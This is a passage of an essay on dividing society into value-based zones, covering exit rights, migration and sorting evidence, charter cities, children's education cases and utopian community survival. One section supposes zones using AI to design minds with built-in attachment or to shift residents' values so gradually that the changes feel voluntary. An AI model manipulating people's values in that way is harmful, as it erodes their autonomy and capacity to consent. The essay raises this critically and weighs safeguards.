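Kukathas thinks the right to leave is almost the only right that members need against their group. He argues that how much someone would lose by leaving affects whether they decide to leave, but not whether they are free to. A surgeon who would give up a large salary by resigning is still free to resign. Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, criticises an essay in which Kukathas also says that groups may not inflict cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Green thinks this limit has no clear basis in the rest of Kukathas's argument.

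Susan Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys and marry young, sometimes against their will. They also learn from childhood to put obedience and family first, so they may struggle to imagine any other life. Because they are unlikely to leave, their leaders have little reason to listen to them. Okin also objects to making women choose between leaving and accepting inequality, since a woman may want to keep her religion and her family and be an equal within them.

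One argument for Kukathas's position is that an authority that guaranteed every woman a realistic chance to leave would have to supervise schooling and marriage in every community. Another is that the outside world may treat a woman no better than her own community did. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) makes the right of exit depend partly on the society a person wants to enter, as well as on the group and the person's position in it.

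Okin's objection holds even if Kukathas is right about what freedom means. The right to leave was supposed to show that people who stay accept how their community treats them, but it doesn't show this about a woman who stays because she has no money and can't read the road signs. Few people would excuse a government for oppressing its citizens just because they can emigrate. Green accepts that people can freely take large risks, but asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that the group's members need no protection beyond the right to leave.

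The framework authority could partly answer Okin's objection without remaking every community. It could run refuges, pay for travel, recognise divorces that a zone refuses to grant, and let any resident speak privately to someone outside. These measures would help a woman who already wants to leave more than one who has never learned that she can.

### Somewhere to go

Leaving also requires a place that will let the person in. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own, but no general right to enter another. In 1939 the liner *St. Louis* left Germany with more than 900 passengers, most of them Jewish refugees. Cuba turned nearly all of them away, and the United States and Canada refused to take them. The ship returned to Europe, where 254 of the passengers later died in the Holocaust.

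John Locke thought that people who had never expressly consented to a government could leave it if they gave up any land they held under it. They could then join another or, in words that Green quotes, "begin a new one, in vacuis locis" (in empty places). Ramsahoye points out that existing states now own nearly all the land, so people who dislike every existing society have nowhere to start a new one. Charter cities, which are new cities with their own special laws, come closest to making this possible.

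One remedy is to require every zone to admit some applicants. This conflicts with the purpose of a partition, because a community that can't choose its members may be unable to keep its way of life. If newcomers added 1% to a zone's population every year, they would make up about 39% of it after 50 years, not counting their children. Zones could be allowed to pay others to take their quota, but applicants no zone wanted might then have no real choice about where they lived.

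Alternatively, the framework authority could run a default zone that takes anyone, like the capital in Alexander's Archipelago. Other zones could then stay selective. For many people, the quality of the default zone would determine *a*. If it were a refugee camp that offered treatment worth $20,000 a year, other zones could treat people nearly that badly even if leaving cost nothing. Those zones might also push out the old and the sick so that the default zone had to look after them. Charging a zone for every person who left would discourage this, but would also give it a reason to stop people from leaving.

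Reserved land would let groups found communities that nobody had thought of at the original division. It would not help someone who leaves without a group, and it could run out. If each generation claimed a tenth of what remained, less than half would be left after seven generations.

With a portable personal share, each person would own some resources that their zone could use only while they lived there. Suppose leaving costs someone $400,000, of which $300,000 is their part of the community's property. If they could take that part with them, leaving would cost $100,000, and by the earlier figures the least they would accept without leaving would rise from $30,000 to $45,000 a year. Other zones would also have a reason to admit them, since they would bring their share.

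A community could still pool the income from its members' shares, but it couldn't own the shares. Hutterites might consider this a betrayal of their faith. The authority would also have to stop people from signing their shares away, or leaders could make signing a condition of membership. If many people left at once, the community might have to sell equipment it needed, unless it could pay them over several years.

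A decent default zone and a small share that nobody can sign away look like the best combination. Someone who left on their own would have somewhere to live and something to live on, while the other zones could still choose their members and hold most of their property in common.

### Minds that never want to leave

All these remedies help people who want to leave. Ramsahoye warns that a zone could use AI to design members whose values match its own from the start. Such a zone would not need walls or high exit costs, because nobody would want to leave. More subtly, a zone could let an AI change existing residents' values so gradually that they experience each change as voluntary.

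A designer could make such a mind value its treatment at home above anything it could get elsewhere. It would then stay even if *c* were zero and the default zone were excellent. A mind that worked without rest for its owner would therefore pass the same test as a contented monk, but its decision to stay would reflect only what its designer had wanted.

Nozick anticipated a version of this when he banned imagining worlds full of willing slaves. A framework authority could similarly forbid anyone to create minds with a built-in attachment to one zone or one master. It would then have to explain how such an attachment differs from the effects of an ordinary upbringing, since most parents hope their children will love the place they come from. One difference is that children can grow up to reject what their parents taught them, and the authority could require that every new mind be able to do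 the same.

Asking for a mind's idealized values may not settle the matter, because its designer could also have chosen the standards by which the mind corrects its errors. The authority would have to check how the zone treats its members against the floor rules, even if none of them complained. Ramsahoye would allow non-violent intervention against a regime that traps its members, but rescuing someone who wants to stay is harder to justify. Moving a designed mind elsewhere might only make it miserable, and changing it so that it was glad to go would repeat what its designer had done. The authority would do better to inspect such designs before anyone runs them.

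## Evidence from moving between towns, states and charter cities

People in most countries can already move to a town with different taxes, schools and neighbours. If they choose towns that suit their values, a partition could rely on people to sort themselves into zones. But if they move mainly for other reasons, many could end up living under rules they dislike.

### Tiebout's model

In the 1950s, leading economists thought that no market could show how much people wanted public goods such as parks and policing. People who admit to wanting them can expect higher taxes, so they have a reason to understate what they want and enjoy what others pay for. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that local government can avoid this problem because people reveal what they want when they choose between towns with different combinations of taxes and services. Parents may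 look for good schools, and golfers for a municipal course. In a footnote, Tiebout adds that people also want "nice" neighbours, and that having more towns to choose from helps with this too.

His model makes seven assumptions, and a partition by values would meet only some of them:

| Tiebout's assumption | Would a partition meet it? |
|---|---|
| Moving costs nothing | Only if the framework authority keeps exit costs very low |
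| People know what every community offers | Not if zones block outside information |
| There are many communities | Probably, given enough land or computing power |
| Jobs tie nobody to a place, because everyone lives on dividends | Yes, if everyone's share pays enough to live on |
| Communities don't affect one another | No |
| Each community has a best size | Often |
| Communities that are too small seek new residents, and those that are too large do the opposite | Partly, though many would also choose members by belief |

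Tiebout's assumption that everyone lives on dividends was unrealistic in 1956, but a rich enough partition might meet it. His assumption that communities have no side effects on each other is harder to meet. He was thinking of a town that suffers when its neighbour has too few police, but if people have nosy preferences, a community can upset its neighbours just by living as it likes.

Communities in Tiebout's model have a best size because some of their resources are fixed. In his example, a town of 13,000 needs 500 yards of beach. If the beach is only 600 yards long, the town can't double its population without crowding it, so latecomers have to find a similar town or settle for something else. Tiebout also considered a version with unlimited communities and no best size. Everyone could then have exactly what they wanted, if necessary by living alone, but he thought it trite to solve the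 problem by "making each person his own municipal government". Yampolskiy's private universes come close to this solution.

### Oates's decentralization theorem

In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates showed that letting each place choose its own level of service is at least as good as imposing one level everywhere, and better if places want different levels. His decentralization theorem assumes that local provision costs no more than central provision and has no effects on other places. *Optimal fiscal federalism* explains that central provision is inefficiently uniform, while local provision fails to account for effects across borders.

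Easton and Weston are hypothetical towns of equal size. Everyone in Easton wants two police patrols a night, and everyone in Weston wants six. Each resident's loss is the square of the gap between what they want and what they get. Every resident therefore loses 4 points under a national rule of four patrols and none under local choice. But separate police forces might let burglars escape across the town line. Local choice is still better if each resident loses less than 4 points from this, and a single force with a uniform rule is better if they lose more.

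The gain from local choice also depends on how well people have sorted themselves into towns. Suppose some of Easton's residents want six patrols, the same proportion of Weston's want two, and each town provides the average number its residents want.

| Residents who want their town's usual number | Patrols in Easton and Weston | Average loss | Loss to each person in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
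| 100% | 2 and 6 | 0 | no minority |
| 90% | 2.4 and 5.6 | 1.44 | 12.96 |
| 50% | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |

When 90% of people live in the right town, the average resident is much better off than under the national rule, but each of the 10% in the wrong town loses more than three times as much as they would under that rule. A partition could similarly suit most people but be very bad for those who end up in the wrong zone.

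The theorem assumes that a central government must treat every place alike. If it could send two patrols to Easton and six to Weston, local choice would have no advantage in this example. Local governments might still know better what their residents want, and they can learn from one another's experiments. Oates (1999), in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism*, discusses such experimentation as "laboratory federalism", which resembles Nozick's filter.

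Help for the poor is harder to leave to local governments. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* cites Jonah Gelbach's finding that differences in US states' welfare payments influenced where recipients moved, and that this led to lower payments. A zone founded to share its wealth with the poor could face the same pressure to lower payments unless it limited entry or the framework authority paid part of the cost.

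### Moving for cleaner air

In *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, Banzhaf and Walsh (2008) tested Tiebout's idea using data on air pollution. They covered urban California with 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, and compared changes in population between 1990 and 2000 with emissions from nearby industrial plants. Plants had to report emissions of certain toxic chemicals, and the figures first became public in 1989. Banzhaf and Walsh made some of the comparisons within a single school district or postal area, to avoid mistaking the effects of schools or local jobs for those of pollution.

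Circles exposed to emissions at the start of the decade lost 10% to 16% of their population relative to circles that weren't. Those whose exposure ended during the decade gained 5% to 7%. These figures weight all circles equally, regardless of population. When Banzhaf and Walsh weighted the circles by population, the loss shrank to between 3% and 5% in most of their estimates, and the gain to about 3%.

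The study is good evidence that some people will move to get something they want, at least over short distances. It's weaker evidence that people with different ideals will separate, because nearly everybody prefers clean air. In the model behind the study, households differ only in income, and richer ones outbid poorer ones for the cleaner places. Average household income also grew by $2,000 to $3,000 less in the circles exposed from the start. Moving could therefore sort people by wealth, even if the zones were supposed to differ only in their values.

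### Places became more alike as moving got cheaper

If people mainly moved to find policies they liked, communities should have grown more different from one another as moving became easier. Rhode and Strumpf (2003), in *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, proved this for a version of Tiebout's model with moving costs and checked it against American records going back to 1850. Moving did become easier. The journey from New York to Los Angeles took about three and a half weeks in 1857 and takes less than eight hours now. A three-minute call across the country cost almost $314 in 1915, in 1998 dollars, and less than a dollar by 1995.

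Communities nevertheless became more alike. In a national sample of municipalities, relative variation in school taxes per person fell by two-thirds between 1880 and 1992. Counties also became more similar in how they voted. Spreading each party's voters evenly across counties would have meant moving 27% as many people in 1892 as under complete political segregation, and 17% as many in 1988.

The Boston area was a partial exception, because Black residents became more concentrated in the city while white residents moved to the suburbs. Rhode and Strumpf think racial discrimination explains this better than a preference for different public services.

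They also report a national housing survey in which only 5% of recent movers gave public services, including schools, as their main reason for moving, while about half gave either work or family and friends. Americans moved often enough to sort themselves if they had wanted to. If two equal groups began evenly mixed across two regions, and 4% of the population moved to their own group's region each year, the groups would separate completely in 12.5 years.

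These findings don't show that people are indifferent to local policy. State funding and rules may have made schools more alike without anyone moving, and Americans' tastes may have converged. The records also end around 1990, before political segregation attracted the most attention.

### Political sorting

In *The Big Sort* (2008), the journalist Bill Bishop argued that Americans were clustering in communities of people who lived and voted alike. He pointed out that about a quarter of voters lived in counties with a landslide presidential result in 1976, and nearly half did in 2004. The political scientists Samuel Abrams and Morris Fiorina replied that presidential results depend heavily on who is running. They preferred party registration, and by that measure places were less politically segregated than a generation earlier.

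More detailed data have since shown that segregation is severe. Brown and Enos, in *Partisan Segregation Project*, used the addresses of all registered US voters, about 180 million people in 2018, and compared each voter's party with those of their 1,000 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. Harvard Gazette's *Democrats and Republicans do live in different worlds* (2021) reports that 98% to 99% of Americans live in areas with partisan segregation, and that members of the two parties live somewhat apart even within a neighbourhood. But the data come from a single date, so they can't show how the segregation arose.

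Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2025), in *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, tracked 143 million voters between 2008 and 2020 in the states that record party registration. They defined a highly segregated county as one where Democrats made up less than 40.3% or more than 79.8% of the voters registered with the two main parties. The share of registered voters living in such counties rose from 20% in 2008 to 25.7% in 2018. They then worked out how much of the change in each party's share came from people moving.

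| Source of change, 2008–2018 | Counties becoming more Democratic | Counties becoming more Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| Young voters registering and older voters dying | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| Other adults joining or leaving the register | 41.5% | 19.6% |
| Switching between the two main parties | −5.5% | 39.6% |
| Switching to or from independent | 5.2% | 9.0% |

Moving explained more of the change in small neighbourhoods, about 23%. Even these figures may be too high, because the study counted people who both moved and changed party as movers.

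Those who did move may not have been looking for political allies. Mummolo and Nall (2017), in *Why Partisans Do Not Sort*, found that people from extremely one-sided areas tended to move to more moderate ones, even if they strongly disliked the other party. Martin and Webster (2018), in *Does Residential Sorting Explain Geographic Polarization?*, suggest that voters choose places for non-political features that correlate with party, so someone who wants a large garden may end up among Republicans without caring how the neighbours vote. Their simulation suggests that the political bias in people's moves is about five times too small to sustain the present geographic divide, so places probably influence how people vote.

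Short moves may be different, because people who move across town can keep their jobs and choose a neighbourhood for other reasons. Gimpel, Newton and Reeves report high levels of sorting in moves within 215 metropolitan areas (*Short-Haul Moves and the Political Geography of Partisanship*).

People also seem to move more when the law differs on something important to them. After the US Supreme Court let states ban abortion in 2022, Dench, Lifchez and colleagues (2025), in *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?*, used change-of-address records to compare states with and without bans. They first estimated that total bans were causing states to lose more than 36,000 residents a quarter, though the abstract of the revised paper gives no number. They found larger effects for people living alone than for families, who may find it harder to move. Some of those who left probably objected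 to the bans on principle, while others may have wanted access to medical care, and change-of-address records can't separate the two motives.

### Charter cities in Honduras

American towns and states can differ only as far as national law allows. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities, which would have much more freedom to set their own rules. A poor country would set aside empty land for a new city, and a foreign government with trusted institutions would help enforce the city's rules. Because the land would be empty at the start, everyone who lived under the rules would have chosen to move there. Romer's model was Hong Kong, which grew rich under British rule and gave China an example to copy. He proposed charter cities to reduce poverty and did not plan to give each moral outlook its own city.

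Honduras amended its constitution in 2011 to allow something similar. Romer was supposed to help oversee the project but withdrew in 2012 after the government made an agreement with a private developer without telling him. In October 2012, the Supreme Court struck down the law. In December, Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber, and in 2013 it passed a new law creating zones for employment and economic development, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. The zones could have their own taxes, regulations and courts, while Honduras kept control of matters such as defence and foreign relations.

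The best-known zone, Próspera, opened in 2020 on the island of Roatán. An American company, Honduras Próspera Inc., runs it and appoints four of the nine members of its council, which is enough to block any decision because decisions need six votes. Residents sign a contract with the zone, and businesses can choose which of several countries' regulations to follow. Próspera is a little like one of Yarvin's corporate territories, but under a national government. Its main attractions have been low taxes and light regulation. In early 2024 it hosted Vitalia, a two-month gathering of people who want to defeat ageing, which is probably the closest it has come to a community built around an ideal.

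Romer had wanted empty land, but Próspera lies beside an existing village, Crawfish Rock. Some villagers feared that the state would take their homes to expand the zone, though the company promised not to accept land taken this way. Many other Hondurans objected to handing public powers to a foreign company. Xiomara Castro, who had campaigned against the zones, became president in January 2022. That April, Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law that allowed them.

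The company said that Honduras had guaranteed its legal position for 50 years. In December 2022 it filed a claim with the World Bank's centre for investment disputes for nearly $10.8 billion, around two-thirds of the government's annual budget. Honduras withdrew from the centre's founding treaty in 2024, but this didn't end the existing case. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. In February 2025 the arbitrators rejected Honduras's argument that the company should first have gone to Honduran courts. Nasry Asfura, whose party had created the zones, became president in January 2026. At that point Próspera was still operating, and the arbitrators had not decided the claim.

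A sympathetic government could create a zone but couldn't bind its successors. The threat of having to pay huge compensation may have helped Próspera survive, though it didn't prevent the repeal. Hondurans who opposed the zones also had reason to complain, since Congress had removed judges who opposed them and the public had never voted on ceding powers to them. A promise of 50 years' autonomy is easier to defend if the people outside the zone have also agreed to it.

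### The Free State Project

The Free State Project tried to bring like-minded people together without asking for any special powers. Jason Sorens, then a graduate student, proposed in 2001 that 20,000 libertarians move to one small state and influence its politics. In 2003 the first 5,000 to sign up chose New Hampshire, which had no general sales tax and no tax on wages. The project reached 20,000 signatures in February 2016, and the signers were then supposed to move within five years.

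By May 2022, organisers counted about 6,200 people who had moved, less than a third of the number who had promised to and about 0.4% of the state's 1.4 million residents. The movers had unusually strong political convictions and had picked the destination together, so most of the public would presumably be even slower to move for their values.

The movers still gained a lot of influence for their number. New Hampshire's House of Representatives has 400 seats, so each member represents only about 3,500 people. One of the movers, Jason Osborne, became its majority leader. But they had to share the state with everyone who already lived there. At a town meeting in Croydon in March 2022, a resident from the movement proposed cutting the school budget from $1.7 million to $800,000, and voters approved the cut by 20 to 14. Two months later, other residents organised a second meeting, where voters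 restored the money by 377 to 2.

### What changes without a state

All these cases took place within countries, which makes the low rate of moving for values hard to interpret. Americans who disagree with their town council keep most of their rights wherever they live, so they would gain little by leaving. They might be much more willing to leave a zone that banned their religion. The response to abortion bans suggests that larger legal differences cause more people to move, but a zone that differed more from its neighbours might also be harder to leave.

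American towns get a good deal of help from the state, too. People who move keep their citizenship and national pensions, and the courts would stop a town that tried to hold them. National law also forbids sellers and landlords to turn people away because of their religion, so a town can't admit only believers. The evidence therefore can't show how well communities would work if they chose all their members, or whether people could move safely between zones with no state above them. Próspera had more freedom than a town, but it still depended on Honduras.

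The studies also measure what people want now, which may differ from what they would want on reflection. If places shape people's politics, as the American research suggests, a zone could become more united without attracting anyone who shared its values, because its young people could grow up agreeing with their neighbours. Even if everyone there were content with the rules, an observer couldn't tell whether they had chosen the zone because of their values or learned their values from living there.

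## Children and others who never chose their community

A zone's founders can say they agreed to its rules, but their children can't. If the founders are mostly young adults and few newcomers arrive, after about 70 years almost everyone in the zone will have been born there.

John Locke thought that a child is born a subject of no government and may choose one on reaching the age of discretion. If so, the question is what a young adult needs in order to choose. Besides the obstacles to leaving that any adult faces, someone who grew up in a closed community may lack the schooling to live anywhere else, or may never have heard that other people live differently.

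Appealing to idealized values doesn't avoid this difficulty, because those values depend on a person's standards for accepting correction, and children get their first standards from the adults who raise them. Someone taught that doubt is a sin might reflect for a century without changing their values.

### Nozick's and Alexander's rules for children

Nozick recognised the problem, remarking that young children must somehow learn "the range of alternatives in the world", but he didn't say how (quoted in Natural Rights Libertarian, *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*). Desyllas (2025) complains in *A Critique of Nozick's Comments on Parental Obligations and Children's Rights* that Nozick hardly seems to have tried to work out what rights children have.

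Natural Rights Libertarian would rather not have the minimal state set a curriculum. Communities that must trade for food and medicine have a reason to teach marketable skills, and trade also brings news of the outside world. This is a weak safeguard, because a few members could do all the trading, and a self-sufficient zone wouldn't need to trade at all. The post also suggests letting adults who received a poor education as children sue their parents or their community's leaders. The threat of damages might deter a rich community, but Hutterite parents, for example, own nothing to pay with, and someone who has never heard of the courts is unlikely to use them.

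Scott Alexander would intervene earlier. In his Slate Star Codex essay on Archipelago, he imagines conservative Christians who start their own community and have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She could use UniGov's free ticket out. But a younger child may not know she can leave, or may think leaving would betray her family, so Alexander makes UniGov's class on the other communities compulsory. He admits this is not a perfect solution.

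### The right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known argument for such intervention in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that adults must hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child is old enough to use them. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off its legs would violate its future right to do so. In the same way, an education that prepares a child for only one kind of life takes away choices that should belong to the adult the child will become.

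William Galston, a political theorist, puts more weight on the freedom of parents and groups. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he argues that a liberal state should protect people's ability to live by their own ideas of what gives life value, including people who never question those ideas. Raising children is a large part of such a life for many parents. Galston therefore opposes making personal autonomy the aim of every child's education. But he also thinks that people must have a real chance to leave their group, and he names four conditions for this. Alexander's class would meet some of them better than others:

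| Galston's condition | What a young person needs | Would Alexander's class provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know that other ways of life exist | Yes |
| Capacity | To be able to assess them | Partly |
| Psychology | To be free from brainwashing | Partly, by offering a second view |
| Fitness | To be able to take part in at least some other ways of life | No |

A common reply to Feinberg is that every upbringing closes some futures. A concert violinist usually has to start young, which takes hours that could have gone into gymnastics. Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that parents can't avoid this by giving a child a little of everything. A child who samples five religions, for instance, misses the experience of growing up wholly inside one.

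This reply refutes the idea that parents should keep as many options open as possible, but it doesn't justify an upbringing that leaves only one. The violinist can still read a contract and apply for an office job, so she could leave music and support herself. Galston's conditions are a better guide here than the number of options, and they are less demanding for parents than Feinberg's standard.

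### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The leading American case on the subject was about two years of school. Wisconsin required children to attend until they turned 16. The Amish, a Christian group who farm and keep apart from modern society, accept schooling up to the eighth grade but object to high school. Three fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, kept their children home after eighth grade, at age 14 or 15. Their lawyer proposed a compromise that Pennsylvania already used, in which Amish teenagers spend three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and otherwise work at home. The state superintendent refused, and a county court fined each father $5.

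The US Supreme Court, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), sided with the Amish fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that only interests "of the highest order" could override a religious claim like theirs. Wisconsin argued that schooling prepares children to be citizens and to support themselves. Burger replied that the county's Amish had no known criminals, nobody on public assistance and nobody out of work. Another year or two of school would therefore add little, he reasoned, while an expert on the Amish had testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy their communities.

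Burger kept the ruling narrow. He thought few other groups could make such a strong case, and he excluded people who reject modern life for philosophical reasons, as Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond. The designers of a partition would have little reason to copy that exclusion, since members of a secular commune may care about their ideals as much as members of any church do.

Justice Byron White agreed with the result but found the case close. He thought some Amish children might want to become physicists or ballet dancers, and that the state could legitimately prepare them for lives they might choose later. He would have seen the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling.

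Justice William Douglas dissented in part in Wisconsin v. Yoder because nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. Yoder's daughter Frieda, who was 15, had testified that her religion was her only reason for leaving school, so Douglas accepted the ruling that her father could keep her out of high school. He wanted new hearings for the other two families. He wrote that keeping a child out of high school puts the child's future at risk, not the parents'. Chief Justice Warren Burger answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and had never claimed that the children wanted to go.

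Douglas was right that the child has the most at stake, but his remedy would mainly help a teenager who already disagrees with her parents and dares to say so. Frieda may well have meant what she said, but it's hard to be sure because she was testifying at her father's trial.

### Can an education for leaving be neutral?

Burger also argued that two more years of school would "in large measure influence, if not determine" a child's religious future. But the same is true of leaving school at 14, so the state can't stay neutral by doing nothing.

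An education can be neutral in its aims and content and still cause some communities to lose far more members than others. A geometry lesson favours no religion, but Amish parents objected to high school life as well as the lessons, because it rewarded competition and drew teenagers away from home at the age when they were supposed to grow into the community.

A recent American ruling makes this effect more important. In the 2022–23 school year, officials in Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced storybooks with gay and transgender themes for young children. They first let parents take their children out of lessons that used the books, then withdrew the option. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that religious parents should have advance notice and the right to excuse their children while their lawsuit continued.

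The lower courts had treated Yoder as a special case about the Amish, but the majority called it a principle of general application. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025) explains that courts must now apply heightened scrutiny if a policy substantially interferes with a child's religious development or poses "a very real threat of undermining" beliefs the parents want to pass on. The school board said it was only exposing children to ideas. The majority disagreed, and added that showing it was only exposure wouldn't settle the matter anyway. The Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2025) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, thought the majority had seriously misread Yoder.

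Alexander's class would probably need a strong justification by that test, because it allows no opt-out and, if it succeeds, some children will leave the faith they grew up in. UniGov could argue that the right to leave is nearly useless to someone who has never heard of it. That seems to justify an exception, even when parents object.

The content could still be more or less fair. Reading, arithmetic and a widely spoken language are easy to defend because they are useful in almost any life, including the one the parents have chosen. The Amish, for example, want their children to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. Describing other communities fairly is harder. Alexander's list always begins with the capital, which UniGov runs and considers inoffensive, and a devout parent might call that an advertisement for the capital. It would be fairer to let each community describe itself and the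 parents' own community reply.

### Secular teaching in New York's Hasidic schools

New York has spent years arguing over how much of this minimum it can enforce. State law requires private schools to offer teaching "substantially equivalent" to that in public schools, as Barclay and Schwartzott (2025) explain in *Substantial Equivalency Law for Nonpublic Schools Amended*. The dispute concerns yeshivas (Jewish religious schools), mainly those of Hasidic and other strictly Orthodox groups. According to Courthouse News, critics say that some of these schools never teach basic maths or history, and classes are usually in Yiddish. Moscow (2026), in *Ultra-Orthodox yeshivas*, introduces a documentary whose makers say that thousands of students a year graduate with little or no secular education. These students know from living in New York that other lives exist, but they may lack the ability to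 live one, which is Galston's fourth condition.

In 2022 the state adopted stricter rules, under which a failing school could lose public money and its students might have to go elsewhere. Yeshiva supporters sued. A trial judge ruled that the state had exceeded its authority, but an appeals court restored the rules in 2024. In June 2025 New York's highest court upheld the state's power to judge the schools. But it held that the rules don't authorise officials to close a school or make parents withdraw their children (New York Appellate Digest, 2025).

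By then the legislature had already weakened the rules. A law of May 2025 ended officials' exclusive control over which schools qualify and let schools qualify through tests phased in over several years. The state education department objected that delaying enforcement until 2032–33 would let entire cohorts pass through elementary school unchecked, according to NY State of Politics' *N.Y. lawmakers defend nonpublic school rule changes in budget* (2025). New York City had told parents at six schools that services for their children would end that June. Agudath Israel, an Orthodox organisation that had campaigned for the law, reports in *NY Court, Citing New Legislation, Stays Yeshiva Shutdowns* that a court then sided with the schools, citing the new law.

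Some current and recent students have sued the state over the 2025 law. At hearings in April 2026, Justice Katherine Levine doubted that the state constitution gives them a right to a sound basic education in a private school. She worried that such a right could "open up the flood gates" to state control of religious schools, as Bloomberg Law's *NY Yeshiva Regulation Row Could 'Open Flood Gates,' Judge Says* (2026) reports. She suggested that whether she dismisses the case might instead depend on the students' right to due process.

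This suit comes closer than Yoder to giving children a hearing, but most of the named plaintiffs are suing through a parent. A child whose parents approve of the school may have nobody to bring a case for them.

The latest dispute is over state financial aid for college. In November 2026 *CHUTZPAH*, an openly partisan article in The Yeshiva World, reported that the education department wants to deny this aid to many yeshiva graduates, namely those whose schools have no official finding of equivalence or qualified through the new tests. The proposal might put pressure on the schools, but it would also take help away from young people who never chose them and now want to study something else.

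A framework authority could face the same political problem. Parents and religious leaders can vote and lobby, while the children can't. If the authority depends on the zones for money or support, its education requirements may be the easiest rules to give up.

### Why high retention is weak evidence of consent

Communities that raise children strictly can point out that most of those children stay. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which studies the Amish, estimates that 85% or more of Amish children now join the church as adults. Douglas cited a 1960s study that found 30% leaving one Pennsylvania church, and reports of up to 50% leaving elsewhere. Burger nevertheless wrote that the court had no specific evidence of such losses.

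Two villages can have the same retention rate even though their children stay for different reasons. Suppose 85 of 100 children stay in each. In the first, all 85 know what else they could do and prefer to stay. In the second, 45 prefer to stay, 20 would leave if they could still see their families, and 20 have never thought of leaving.

Amish practice is better evidence of consent than the rate. People choose in late adolescence whether to be baptised and take on the church's obligations, and those who leave before baptism generally avoid the shunning that baptised members face if they leave. But they make this choice with only eight years of schooling, and nearly everyone they love belongs to the community.

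A framework authority could learn more by making it easier to leave. It could offer every 18-year-old a year of housing and teaching in another zone, with a guaranteed right to return. If 85% still came home, the community could say much more confidently that those young people had chosen it. A fall to 50% wouldn't prove that the community had mistreated anyone, since some might have left for higher wages or a bigger city.

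### Minds created inside a zone

A digital mind created inside a zone has no more chosen its community than a child has, and perhaps nobody outside knows it exists. Courts usually let parents speak for their children because most parents love them, but a company that creates a million workers hasn't earned that trust. Asking the mind itself, as Douglas proposed for children, would also fail if its creator had designed it to give the answer the creator wanted.

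The framework authority could instead appoint a guardian from outside the zone, much as family courts appoint someone to represent a child when the parents' interests conflict with the child's. The guardian would need to know about each new mind, speak to it privately and be able to bring a case on its behalf. With a million minds to represent, the guardian would probably have to be an AI too. The creator should have no say in choosing the guardian.

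Under Kosoy's proposal, a created mind would get only what its creator chose to give it. If creators had to endow new minds from their own shares, the guardian could hold each endowment in trust until the mind could decide where to live. The endowment would have to be large enough to keep the mind running elsewhere. Otherwise a creator could divide one share among so many minds that none of them would have enough to leave.

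## How long utopian communities last

Rules about leaving and about children assume that a zone's community will last at least a generation. Most communities built around an ideal did not last that long. In the nineteenth century, more than 100,000 people took part in over 100 communal experiments in the United States, where land was cheap and the authorities usually left them alone. Few lasted more than a decade, according to *19th Century American Utopias as Destratification Experiments* (Schwartz, 1974).

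### Kanter's commitment devices

In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communities founded between 1780 and 1860 to find what the surviving ones had in common. She called a community successful if it lasted at least 25 years, about one generation, and nine of the 30 did.

Kanter thought members stay because leaving would cost them too much, because they are fond of the group, or because they believe in its rules. Twaddle (1982), in *Group Mechanisms and Group Cohesion*, explains that a community can strengthen each of these motives by weakening its members' outside ties and by binding them to the group:

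| Motive for staying | Weakening outside ties | Binding members to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving | Sacrifice, such as giving up alcohol, meat or sex | Investment, such as signing over all one's property |
| Affection | Renunciation, such as limiting contact with outsiders | Communion, such as shared work and rituals |
| Belief in the rules | Mortification, such as public confession | Transcendence, such as awe of a leader or doctrine |

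The successful communities generally used more of these devices. But all nine were religious, so Kanter's comparison can't show whether the devices or the faith kept them going.

Her method also made long-lived communities more likely to be credited with a practice. Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, cite the objection that she counted a practice such as celibacy even if a community followed it for only part of its existence. Suppose every community has a 3% chance each year of taking up celibacy, and celibacy has no effect on survival. A community that lasts 60 years would have an 84% chance of taking it up at some point, compared with 11% for one that lasts four years. Celibacy would seem to help communities last, but only because long-lived communities had more time to adopt it.

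### Religious and secular communities

Larger studies have repeatedly found that religious communities last longer than secular ones. In 2000, the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 nineteenth-century American communes. Schwartz gives averages from a 1905 survey by Bushee. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, summarise historical studies by Stephan and Stephan and by Hine, and add their own modern data.

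| Study | Communities | Measure | Religious | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bushee | Nineteenth-century American | Average life | 24 years | Under 4 years |
| Stephan and Stephan | 143 American, 1776–1900 | Survived 10 years | 63% | 17% |
| Hine | 17 Californian | Average life | 20 years | 10 years |
| Sosis | 200 nineteenth-century American | Survived 20 years | 39% | 6% |
| Bader and colleagues | 454 modern American | Survived from 1995 to 2000 | 86% | 78% |

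If the risk of closing was the same every year, Sosis's figures imply about 5% of religious communes and 13% of secular ones closed annually. At those rates, a partition with 1,000 secular zones would lose about 130 communities in its first year, and the framework authority would need a rule for what happens to their land.

### Why sacrifices might help

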